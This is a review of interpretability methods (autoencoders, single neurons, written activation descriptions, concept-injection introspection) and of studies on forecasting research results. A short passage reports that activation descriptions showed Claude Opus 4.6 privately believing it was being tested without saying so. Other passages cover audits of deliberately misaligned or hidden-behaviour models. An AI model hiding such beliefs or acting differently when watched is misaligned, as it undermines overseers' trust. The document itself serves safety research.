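Shi and colleagues conclude that the recovered features do support useful detection and intervention in particular settings. The more ambitious hope, that autoencoders would break a model into its true parts, has lost support even at Anthropic, where it began. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the company's interpretability team had historically focused on fully understanding models by decomposing them into interpretable components. Over the previous year, the team had shifted towards work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

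The checks predicted this outcome fairly well. Random networks and linear probes were familiar controls by October 2023, and researchers could have run either on public models immediately. However, the checks did not indicate that the method might still be useful for discovery, because nobody had yet stated that claim separately.

### The return to single neurons

Autoencoders became popular partly because researchers had rejected the simpler method of studying a network's neurons one at a time. In 2023 Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* described uninterpretable neurons as a serious roadblock to understanding language models.

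The neurons in question sit inside a transformer's MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process one position in the text at a time. Given an input x, a neuron in many recent models computes

a = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x)

and adds a × w to the model's running activation. The vectors g, u and w are fixed after training. SiLU is a smoothed version of ReLU, so the first factor works as a gate. The second factor can be positive or negative, so a neuron can push the activation in either of two opposite directions, called its poles.

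Researchers gave up on neurons mainly because of polysemanticity, the tendency of one neuron to respond to several unrelated things. The most famous example is a neuron in an image network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons in language models looked even less interpretable. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, the median neuron of a small one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. In an OpenAI project from the same year, only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure.

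*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition, which had seemed to explain polysemantic neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons and the network represents two features with the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). The directions are at right angles, so the features don't interfere, yet the first neuron responds equally to both.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that the field had misread its main evidence. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped produce some of that evidence, including a circuit in the image network InceptionV1 that seemed to spread a "car" feature across unrelated dog neurons. The original account was that later neurons would recover the car feature from these dog neurons. According to Cammarata, none of them do, and no one has published a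 second circuit of that kind.

Cammarata attributes the untidy late layers of InceptionV1 to faults in its architecture and to weak tools. Researchers had originally found almost no easily interpretable neurons in the last layer, but 99% to 100% were easily interpretable after ordinary architectural improvements, with the same model size and training data. Retrained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. Larger versions had separate neurons for particular kinds of car, where a smaller version might have one neuron for all cars.

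A preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B estimated that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata attributes most of the apparent polysemanticity to gradual growth. One neuron detected "iy" early in training, then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think it had two unrelated jobs.

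This explanation gives the analyst a lot of freedom, because enough intermediate steps can connect almost any two inputs. Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% depends on what counts as one thing and on how many of a neuron's weaker responses the analyst includes. Researchers could measure the problem with a planted control, by making artificial neurons that each join the responses of two real ones chosen at random and counting how often the same analysts find a story linking the two halves.

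#### Sparsity and descriptions

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, has firmer measurements. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each word or word fragment to a few of its many alternative MLP blocks. Setting the weakest 92.2% of these blocks' neuron activations to zero raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had either one function or one that mattered far more than the rest.

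They also had research agents write a description of each neuron and tested whether the description could predict its behaviour. Using the descriptions, a second model distinguished texts that activate a neuron from random texts with 95% accuracy. Random texts are an easy comparison, because a keyword search would also pass this test for a neuron that responds to Colorado. Texts about Utah or Denver would make the test harder. In a more demanding test, they switched the neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair.

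An Anthropic Fellows project published similar conclusions in November 2026. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined both what activates neurons and what they add to a model's output. It interpreted the neurons' outputs with the J-lens, a tool from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) that shows which concepts a model is ready to put into words.

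One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates on both a question about password-cracking software and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the model more likely to write "John", first for the program John the Ripper and then for the evangelist, although its inputs alone make it look polysemantic. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

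That figure is consistent with the older evidence because the two measure different things. The older studies tested whether a neuron's inputs have something in common, and this neuron's inputs still don't. A researcher tracing how a model arrives at the word "John" cares about the neuron's output, but a neuron that also responds to the Gospels is a poor choice for detecting password cracking.

#### Objections to the new evidence

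The most detailed objection so far applies the new-model check. Goodfire's sparsity figure came from one model, so *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons each model had to keep for each word or word fragment to limit the rise in its loss to 2.9%.

| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per word or fragment | Increase |
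|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The share of neurons needed fell with model size in all four families, for example from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3. This matches the direction of Goodfire's result. But the total number of neurons in Gemma 3 grew 36-fold over the same range, so the number needed still rose steeply, to 286,000 in the largest model. That is too many for anyone to read for every word, even if each neuron has a clear meaning.

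Goodfire's 92.2% figure also left out a block that is always on. With that block counted, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, and inneratom-ai reduced this to 12% by ranking all the neurons together. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from how the model sorts words among its blocks. inneratom-ai has not yet run this analysis on the model Goodfire tested, and plans a separate labelling study of the 90% claim.

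*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) questions the choice of texts behind the results. Interpretability is supposed to help with unexpected behaviour, so the post argues that the descriptions should be tested on gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns that the model must learn from the prompt. It also suggests checking whether an explanation is more informative than reading the prompt, the same text baseline that deception probes needed.

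*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* provides direct evidence on the other side. It found that neurons explained AlexNet, an older image network, less completely and less understandably than principal components of its activations did. This is consistent with Cammarata's account, which holds that neuron quality depends on architecture, but that dependence makes it harder to say in advance which networks are "clean".

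Disagreement about superposition matters less than it may seem. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the running activation that connects the layers, but not in the neurons, where interference would cause too much noise. If that is right, the case for single neurons is stronger, but the overlap that probes and autoencoders were designed to handle is still present when they are applied to the running activation.

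#### Comparing neurons with trained tools

One practical advantage of neurons is that they require no additional training. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, which the research group Transluce first published in November 2025, makes this case. It repeated an earlier case study that had used trained replacements for a model's MLP blocks, and got analogous results from the neurons themselves.

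Results on safety tasks are mixed. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that selected neurons detect harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Such classifiers also outperformed sparse autoencoders. Used as steering vectors, neurons did about as well as trained methods, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. Neurons also need no training.

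Here the checks may have misled researchers. In 2023, autoencoder features did better than neurons in a blinded comparison, and by the usual standards that was a good reason to drop neurons. But the comparison used a one-layer model, and the best-known examples of polysemanticity came from an image network with unusual faults. Researchers could have run at least part of a test on larger language models in 2023, although the agents that now examine neurons in bulk came later. Rejecting neurons looks premature, but it is too early to say it was wrong. The 90% figure comes from the people who proposed it, and they call it preliminary.

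### Written descriptions of activations

A natural language autoencoder replaces the long list of feature strengths with ordinary text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced the method in May 2026. It uses two copies of the language model under study. One copy, the verbaliser V, turns an activation h into a written description. The other, the reconstructor R, sees only the description and tries to recover the activation. Reinforcement learning trains both copies together to make the error small:

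error = ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

A description that leaves out something important leads to a poor reconstruction, so the training rewards informative text. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

The error alone can't guarantee that a description means what it appears to mean. Suppose we take a trained pair, V and R, and change V to swap the words "lawyer" and "baker" in its descriptions and R to swap them back before reading. Every reconstructed activation stays the same, so the error does too, but every description that mentions either profession is now wrong. CCS had the same problem, because its loss could not distinguish truth from other ways of dividing the questions.

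Such a complete swap is unlikely, because both copies begin as language models that already use the two words normally. Smaller departures from ordinary meaning are more plausible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being interpretable or faithful, but in their measurements on three Claude models, the descriptions became more informative during training.

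The other difficulty is telling what the descriptions add to the model's input text. A 2025 study, *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?*, examined earlier methods that used one language model to describe another's activations. Those methods could succeed on common benchmarks without access to the activations, because the input text contained the answers. In controlled experiments, the descriptions often reflected information stored in the describing model, even when the model under study stored different information.

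Some of the new results are open to the first criticism. For example, natural language autoencoders can reveal a user's gender or occupation when the context implies it, but a careful reader of the conversation could infer the same thing. A model's beliefs about being tested are harder to judge, because a reader might notice that a scenario looks artificial and guess that the model had noticed too. To rule this out, researchers need cases where two models read the same text but believe different things about it, and the descriptions must differ in the same way.

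The second criticism takes a new form here. Because the verbaliser starts as a copy of the model it describes, the two contain much the same information. This removes the mismatch found in 2025 but makes guesswork harder to detect. If an activation reveals only that the text concerns a suspicious test, the verbaliser could fill in the reasoning a similar model would probably produce. Its description would often be correct, even though most of it did not come from the activation.

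Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did more than earlier researchers to address such doubts. They checked their case studies with independent methods, including other interpretability techniques and changes to the prompts. They also tested natural language autoencoders on a benchmark in which AI agents had to investigate a deliberately misaligned model from start to finish. Agents with the autoencoders did better than the baselines and could succeed even without the misaligned model's training data. This is direct evidence of usefulness, which sparse autoencoders lacked for years.

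Kantamneni, who led the 2025 comparison of sparse autoencoders with probes, is one of the new method's lead researchers, so the team knew about the earlier criticism. It is too early to know the outcome. The checks predict that some descriptions will restate the input or contain plausible guesses, but the audit results suggest that the method will still be useful. Outsiders can test this because the team released trained versions for several popular open models.

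### Reported introspection

The introspection experiments use a model's reports about itself as an interpretability method. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) explains that people can usually say what they are thinking about, although philosophers and psychologists disagree about what this ability consists of. A language model's statements about its internal states are hard to assess because it was trained on many human descriptions of thinking and could imitate them.

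In 2025 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic proposed concept injection as a way around this. The experimenter computes a steering vector for a concept, such as bread, and adds it to the model's activations on a prompt that never mentions bread. The experimenter then asks the model whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. Because the experimenter knows what was injected and when, they can mark the answers right or wrong.

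*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) reported that models could sometimes notice and name a concept injected into them. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 generally did best. Lindsey claims "some functional introspective awareness" but stresses that it is highly unreliable. Space Daily's *Researchers slipped a single word, 'bread', directly into an AI model's own* (2026) gives the success rate as about one in five, with no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. These control trials matter as much as the successes. If the real false-alarm rate were 3%, there would be no false alarms in 100 trials only about 5% of the time, so a false-alarm rate near the 20% success rate is very unlikely.

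#### Evidence for a real ability

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) repeated the experiment on open models with up to 500 concepts and replicated the basic effect. Gemma3-27B and Qwen3-235B detected injections at moderate rates with no false alarms under several versions of the prompt. One version told the model to name any concept it liked if it had detected nothing, so it could mention an injected concept such as bread without claiming a detection. But false alarms rose when the prompt described injections as strong associations or simply asked whether the model noticed anything unusual.

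The paper also compared models at different stages of training. Before any chat training, Gemma3-27B reported an injection in about 40% of trials with one and 42.3% of trials without one, so its answers did not indicate whether an injection had occurred. In OLMo-3.1-32B, a model with public snapshots, the ability to detect injections first appeared after training on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. After a standard version of this training, the detection rate exceeded the false alarm rate by about 14 percentage points. The gap was close to zero when the researchers shuffled the preferences and strongly negative when they reversed them.

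Chat training may also hide part of the ability by teaching models to deny having thoughts. Removing the refusal direction from Gemma3-27B raised its detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. But the model named the right concept in only 24.1% of the injected trials. Kulveit (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, similarly found that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model denied the injection in its replies, although its internal activations showed clear signs of detection. Giving the model an accurate explanation of how introspection might work in AI raised its sensitivity from 0.3% to 39.9%, with only a 0.6% increase in false alarms.

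Naming the concept is less impressive than noticing the injection, because adding a "bread" vector late in the network makes the model more likely to write "bread", as in any steering experiment. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* therefore concentrates on detection, and traces it to two groups of features. One group maintains the model's default answer, "no". The other responds to injected vectors in many different directions and suppresses the first group, which lets the model answer "yes".

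#### Unusual states and altered states

This mechanism also fits a simpler explanation, that the model detects something unusual but not its source. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) points out that the original experiment cannot distinguish the two explanations. "My activations were altered" and "my current state is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials.

Singh and colleagues added a third kind of trial, in which they used only the prompt to push the model towards a concept and did not alter its activations. A model that recognises tampering should answer "no" in these trials. Four open models often reported an injection, even when instructed to distinguish the two cases. The researchers could not repeat the original experiment, because only Anthropic can alter the activations of its Claude models.

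They also set a stricter standard for introspection in a strong sense, which requires the model to have access to something the input doesn't reveal and to represent facts about its own representations. A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a certain number passes a threshold would detect injections reliably, but few people would say that it introspects. By this standard, high accuracy alone can't show that a model introspects, so researchers would also need evidence about how the model arrives at its report. Lindsey claims only a functional ability, and Singh and colleagues accept that this is a weaker claim.

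Another line of work failed the ordinary checks more clearly. In these experiments, researchers sort a model's activations into groups and test whether the model can learn from examples which group a new input belongs to. Success is supposed to show that the model has access to its own activations. Singh and colleagues replaced the meaningful labels with ones from a probe trained on random labels, much like Hewitt and Liang's control tasks. The models' accuracy fell almost to the level they would reach by always guessing the most common group.

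In one such study, the labels recorded how strongly a model held on to a fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France, when the prompt contradicted it. Llama 3 70B predicted the labels for its own knowledge with 46% accuracy, and Gemma 3 27B with 48%. Simple probes that received only the input vectors for two names, such as "France" and "Rome", scored 50% and 57%. The probes had no information about what happened inside the model, so the models' accuracy is not evidence of introspection.

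#### The review of December 2026

In the review *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) reran existing concept-injection experiments on a wide range of models and tested several explanations that don't involve introspection. Shiller also examined the relationship between accurate answers and models' tendency to deny having mental states. Shiller calls the overall results "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors can explain much of the apparent introspection and generally undermine the case for it.

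Shiller considers the question open. The strongest candidates are commercial models that outsiders cannot test directly, and Shiller argues that the companies with access now have to show that their models really are different. Until they do, the interpretation of the effect remains doubtful, even though the effect has replicated. The checks predicted this well. A researcher could have planted a misleading prompt in 2025 with existing technology, and the need to separate "unusual" from "altered" follows from the design of the original trials.

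### How the checks performed

The table shows where the methods stood in December 2026. Here, "useful" means only that the method does something a simpler one does not.

| Method | Check that mattered most | Did the checks predict the outcome? | Present standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Random network, plain probe | Mostly | Weak as classifiers, possibly useful for discovery |
| Single neurons | Comparison with autoencoder features | Probably misled | Promising, with key figures still preliminary |
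| Natural language autoencoders | Reading the input text | Too early | Useful in audits, faithfulness uncertain |
| Reported introspection | Misleading prompt | Yes, for open models | Effect replicated, interpretation doubtful |

Four methods are too few to estimate a success rate, and they are not a random sample, since researchers publish more about controversial methods. Even so, in these four cases the checks were good at identifying claims that went too far but poor at predicting how much of a claim would remain after researchers narrowed it. Someone who dropped sparse autoencoders after the random-network result would have been right about the scores, but could not have known whether the features might still help researchers discover something new.

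The case of neurons also shows that a comparison with a rival method is only as reliable as the score it uses. In 2023, autoencoder features beat neurons on tests of how easily people or language models could describe them. Two years later, random networks did well on the automated version of those tests. The result that had counted most against neurons therefore depended partly on a measure that had not passed a sanity check.

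## How well researchers and AI models predict which results will hold

Written checks are useful only if they predict better than informed people would without them. Interpretability researchers guess which results will hold whenever they choose a project or advise a student, but they rarely attach a probability, and most of their published predictions lack a test or a deadline. Neighbouring fields have better data. Social scientists have bet on the outcomes of replications for years, and machine learning researchers have begun to measure how well people and language models predict experimental results.

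### Predictions on public record

In 2020 Leavitt and Morcos warned that interpretability researchers relied too much on unverified intuition. An attractive picture can make people feel they understand a network whether or not it reflects the network, and people who judge pictures by eye tend to see what they expect. They also cited two experiments on whether saliency maps help people predict what a network will do. The maps made no difference in the 2017 experiment and helped only slightly in the 2020 one.

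Later failures fit this warning, but it deserves only modest credit as a forecast. The damaging tests of saliency maps had appeared two years earlier, so it did not predict those results. It was also too general to help anyone choose between methods, since it applied equally to CCS, steering, sparse autoencoders and any method that might have turned out well.

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, was more specific in a 2023 series of posts criticising the field. He wrote that "contrastive probing" would be a better name for CCS, and a few months later a critic showed that the contrast pairs accounted for almost all of CCS's performance. Casper also argued that finding a small part of a network that can do a task doesn't show that the whole network does the task that way, since researchers had found working parts inside random networks. Mahale's conflicting circuits later gave this worry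 some support.

Two other claims in the same post look worse today. The post called the general approach behind CCS promising, and it described detecting deception as almost the same technical problem as detecting trojans, which are hidden triggers planted in a model. Smith and colleagues' distinction between reflexes and strategic deception has since cast doubt on that comparison. Judging the series only by the first pair of claims would overstate how accurate its predictions were.

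In 2024, before Anthropic published its next paper on sparse autoencoders, Casper listed ten things the paper might do. He gave three of them probabilities of 80% to 99% and the other seven 5% to 25%. He later judged that all three likely things had happened and none of the unlikely ones had.

A common way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. Casper's ten predictions score about 0.02. His probabilities add up to 3.74, so he expected the paper to do slightly more of the ten things than the three it did.

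This is a very good score, but some of the questions were easy, and Casper graded the answers himself. The questions were also about which experiments the paper would contain, not whether its results would hold. He acknowledged that some of his earlier predictions about the field had been wrong.

#### The CCS poll

Farquhar and colleagues had been keen on CCS and had spent a lot of time trying to build a deception detector with it. When they published their critique in December 2023, five of the six polled themselves on its prospects. They were more than 95% confident that CCS was unlikely to directly help implement alignment strategies, and 70% confident that the same was true of unsupervised consistency-based methods in general.

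The first forecast looks right, because three years later there is no sign that anyone uses CCS to align a deployed model. If it is right, its Brier score is at most 0.05² = 0.0025. The second forecast's score depends on whether internal coherence maximisation, which later produced a chat assistant about as good as one trained with human supervision, counts as direct help from a consistency-based method. If it does, the forecast was wrong and scores 0.49. But logical consistency contributes little to the method's success, and if it is excluded for that reason, the score is 0.09. The poll had no rule for settling this and no deadline.

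Both forecasts also came after the experiments. A forecast in December 2022 would have saved much more work, and the best evidence of what people believed then is how they spent their time. The moderator who featured the team's post on a research forum knew of dozens of people who had wanted to start research on CCS in the previous year or two. They could all have read the original paper, whose formulas and PCA results already contained the warning signs. If wanting to work on a method counts as predicting that it will succeed, then many people predicted wrongly, though nobody recorded this as a failed forecast.

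### Replication markets in social science

In a replication market, researchers trade contracts that pay one dollar if a planned replication succeeds and nothing if it fails. If a contract costs 30 cents, a trader who thinks success is 50% likely can expect to gain 20 cents by buying it. These purchases push the price up, so the final price serves as the group's estimate of the probability of success.

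Michael Gordon, Domenico Viganola and colleagues pooled four such projects in *Predicting replicability* (2021), covering 103 published findings, about half of which had replicated. If a price above 50 cents counts as a prediction of success, the markets were right 73% of the time. Market prices had a correlation of 0.58 with the outcomes. Averaging the participants' own probability estimates did almost as well, with a correlation of 0.56.

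A more recent test gave weaker results. In *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2025), Alexandru Marcoci and colleagues had groups discuss and rate 100 claims from a new and hurried area of research, then ran 29 replications. Experienced participants classified 61% of the claims correctly and beginners 69%, a difference that was not statistically significant. This area of research may be a closer match for interpretability, where methods are also new and researchers often publish before peer review.

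Forecasters in social science can also use the sample sizes and p-values in the original papers, and Gordon and colleagues found that the p-values were related to whether a finding replicated. Many interpretability papers give no comparable statistic. Traders in the markets also bet only on whether an effect will appear again. A trader who bet in 2022 that CCS would achieve similar accuracy on similar questions would probably have won without knowing whether it had found truth.

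### Predicting which idea will score higher

Several experiments in machine learning have tested forecasts of which of two ideas will perform better. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) used pairs of ideas from conference papers, such as two ways of getting round a model's safety training. Each paper had compared the two ideas on at least three benchmarks, and the idea that won on more of them counted as better.

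The team recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing, five for each of five topics, to judge 45 pairs. The researchers spent an average of nine minutes on each pair.

| Forecaster | Correct on 45 pairs (%) |
|---|---|
| Majority of five experts | 48.9 |
| Best expert on each topic, chosen afterwards | 60.0 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned and able to search papers | 64.4 |

The experts' majority vote got 22 pairs right, about as many as coin tosses would, although 68% of the experts had published on their assigned topic. Each expert agreed with the majority 75% of the time, only slightly more than the 69% expected from five people tossing coins. The chance figure is above 50% because each person's own vote counts towards the majority.

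The 60% for the best experts needs a similar correction. With about nine pairs per topic, the best of five people guessing independently at random would average about 69%, so the 60% is not evidence that some of the experts could predict results. They may still have had some skill, since the margin of error on 45 pairs is about 15 percentage points and these pairs were harder than average. The fine-tuned model got 77% right on the full set of 1,585 pairs.

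That model learned from 6,000 older pairs. Before this training, GPT-4.1 scored about 51%, and other leading models did little better. Wen and colleagues showed the models each pair in both orders and counted an answer as correct only if the model picked the better idea both times. Guessing at random each time would have scored 25%, so the 51% that they describe as random guessing may reflect some knowledge alongside a strong preference for the idea shown first or the idea shown second.

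Fine-tuning worked when the model learned only the outcomes. When it also learned to write out its reasoning, using its own explanations that had led to correct answers, accuracy was 48%. The successful version therefore makes predictions without giving reasoning that a researcher could check. Wen and colleagues also tested whether the model relied on shortcuts by adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas, which made little difference. In a subset where the more mathematically complex idea had lost, the complexity often misled the human experts but not the model. Garriga-Alonso's suspicion of research that requires a lot of mathematics would have helped the experts in those cases.

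The model was 63.6% accurate on unpublished ideas. It could not have recalled their results from published papers, but the test covered only 35 ideas.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) introduces a larger dataset of 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards. A fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters was right on 77.1% of the test pairs, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5, a much larger model without this training. A version that also explained its choices reached 71.4%.

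In this study's main test, Mule and colleagues divided ideas from the same years between the training and test sets. The model could therefore learn which kinds of method were winning at the time, so the test was not quite a forecast. The model also showed some transfer in separate tests on later papers from other fields and on the pairs from the 2025 study.

Both studies also take published scores as the truth, and those scores often come from people who want their own method to win. A system that learns from them may partly learn what authors tend to report rather than which results hold. For example, CCS narrowly beat PCA in the original paper, so a forecaster who picked CCS would have been marked correct, even though the narrow margin was a reason to doubt the result.

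### Predicting the size of an effect

Someone choosing between many experiments also needs to know how much each one might achieve. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had three models propose and carry out 288 changes to programs for eight machine learning tasks, such as identifying dog breeds. Five models then predicted each new score from the existing code, the proposed change and the edited code. Excluding failed runs and unusable predictions left 269 changes.

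The table gives R², the share of variation that predictions and outcomes have in common, and the slope from regressing predictions on outcomes. The last column can be calculated from these two figures.

| Model | R² | Slope | Direction correct (%) | Actual change per unit predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 82 | 0.80 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 78 | 0.72 |
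| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56 | 76 | 0.68 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 72 | 0.72 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 69 | 0.62 |

Because every slope is below 1, Bansal and colleagues conclude that the models underestimate large changes. This is true of changes that turned out to be large, but it doesn't mean that the models should make bolder predictions. Forecasters with incomplete information ought to stay closer to the average, much as someone who knows only the month should predict an ordinary temperature for it. If p is the prediction and a the actual change, the slope and R² are:

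slope = Cov(p, a) / Var(a)

R² = Cov(p, a)² / (Var(p) × Var(a))

For a forecaster who makes the best use of limited information, Cov(p, a) equals Var(p), so the slope and R² both reduce to Var(p)/Var(a). The ideal slope is therefore R², not 1. All five models have slopes above their R², so their predictions are too extreme. Dividing R² by the slope gives the actual change to expect for each unit of predicted change. When Opus 5.5 predicts an improvement of one unit, the actual improvement averages about 0.8 units.

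The predictions could still save a lot of computing time. Under a simple statistical model, the idea a forecaster ranks highest achieves a fraction √R² of the best idea's gain over the average idea. That fraction is 70% for Opus 5.5 and 36% for Kimi K3. But performance varied a lot between tasks. GPT-6 Astra's R² ranged from 0.81 on one task to 0.02 on another, and someone with a new task wouldn't know in advance which to expect.

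The experiment's task may also have been easier than choosing real projects. In half of the cases, Bansal and colleagues asked for changes that would make the score worse, to get a range of outcomes. Researchers normally choose between ideas that somebody expects to work, and it may be harder to predict whether those will raise or lower the score. The study has no human forecasters for comparison.

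### What benchmarks of research taste measure

Three benchmarks from 2026 are meant to measure research taste, but each scores a different thing. One compares a model's choices with experts' preferences, another measures how efficiently a model reaches a good result, and the third compares a model's proposals with what researchers later published.

#### Agreement with experts

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored each proposal separately, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale and felt strongly confident about. A model gets a pair right if it prefers the same proposal as that researcher.

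Other researchers agreed with these labels an estimated 77% of the time. Baig and colleagues calculated this from the scores of the two researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion, picking one of their scores at random for each proposal. Before the discussion and filtering, researchers agreed with one another on only 53% of pairs, hardly more than chance. The 77% therefore describes clear cases, and agreement about an ordinary pair of proposals is likely to be lower.

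The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%. If 19 independent guessers each answered 92 questions, the best score would average about 60%, so this is weak evidence of ability. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it was allowed more reasoning, which is harder to explain as luck. It also scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same set-up, the model got only about 4 of the other 18 pairs right. Baig and colleagues found that models paid too much attention to how well a proposal answered the question in the prompt, which the researchers had been told not to do.

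All the other models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored within two standard deviations (about 10 percentage points) of chance. Those two were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. Small differences between models therefore mean little, but none came close to the estimate for human researchers.

None of this shows how well anyone predicts results, because nobody carried out the proposals. Experts can agree and still be wrong, as the enthusiasm for CCS showed. *rTaste* (2026) describes an earlier series of experiments in which expert reviewers rated ideas from language models as more novel than ideas from human researchers, but the models' advantage disappeared once researchers had carried the ideas out. The paper also cites evidence that language models asked whether a proposal is sound are strongly biased towards approving it.

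#### Efficient experimenting

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) scores a model's research taste by the results of the experiments it designs. The model receives a research problem and designs a series of experiments. A second AI system, the same in every run, writes the code and reports the results, so the model's programming skill should matter less. Each run has a budget of 40 hours on one graphics processor. If the best human expert needs 40 hours to reach a certain score and the model needs 20, the model's compute multiplier is 40/20 = 2.

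Twenty-four experts attempted eight tasks, with at least two experts on each, and Jaffe and Sherburn used the best attempt as the human baseline. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The frontier models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. But the quality of their final results, relative to the experts', has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. The models have mainly become faster at reaching a given score.

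TasteVal is the strongest evidence that an AI model can exceed experts at some part of research judgement, but its tasks are also the least like choosing a method early. A model in TasteVal starts with a problem that someone else has chosen, and if its first guess is poor, it loses a few hours before the next result corrects it. Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose tasks that give quick feedback and are easy to verify. A researcher who adopted CCS in 2022 might have waited a year for the equivalent correction.

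Efficient experimenting could still be useful for checking methods. Checks such as planting a distracting word or comparing a probe with random ones give an answer within hours, so they resemble TasteVal tasks more than long-range forecasts do. TasteVal doesn't test whether the models would think of those checks without being told.

#### Resemblance to later research

Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, gave language models papers published through 2025 and asked them to propose new research. They compared more than 90,000 proposals with papers that human researchers published in 2026, in four areas including code generation and automated research.

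The comparison covers both the literature a proposal cites and its ideas. To compare ideas, a language model divides each abstract into five parts, including the problem, the motivation and the proposed approach, and judges whether a human paper and a proposal match on each. Rarer matches count for more. If a fraction p of human papers match another human paper on a part, that part gets the weight −log₂ p, so the weight is 1 when half of the papers match and 3 when an eighth do.

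The models reached about 26% of the human level on citations and 18% on ideas. The human level is low, since the 2026 papers matched one another on only about 11% to 14% of the weighted parts. Models often chose the same problems as human researchers but rarely the same concrete approaches. Models trained before 2026 matched more ideas than later models, so the results don't seem to depend on having seen the answers.

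A low match could mean that the models had good ideas people had missed. Zhong and colleagues tested this by having experts review proposals and human papers without knowing which was which. Proposals that resembled no human paper got the worst reviews, which suggests that most of them were weaker. This evidence is again expert judgement rather than experimental results.

The benchmark also rewards following fashion. Suppose someone had run it on interpretability using only papers published by the end of 2023. A model that proposed many projects on sparse autoencoders would have matched the next year's papers well. A model that proposed testing sparse autoencoders on random networks would probably have matched fewer papers, but it would have been more useful for deciding which methods will survive.

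### How long findings about language models last

Forecasters usually start from a base rate, the share of similar claims that held up in the past. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, provide one for findings about language models. They repeated 50 widely cited experiments on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026, fitted a trend to each effect and compared its size in September 2026 with the size in the original paper. They count a finding as expired if no more than a fifth of the original effect remains.

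| Result | Findings | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 | 44 |
| Weakened | 17 | 34 |
| Persisted | 8 | 16 |
| Strengthened | 3 | 6 |

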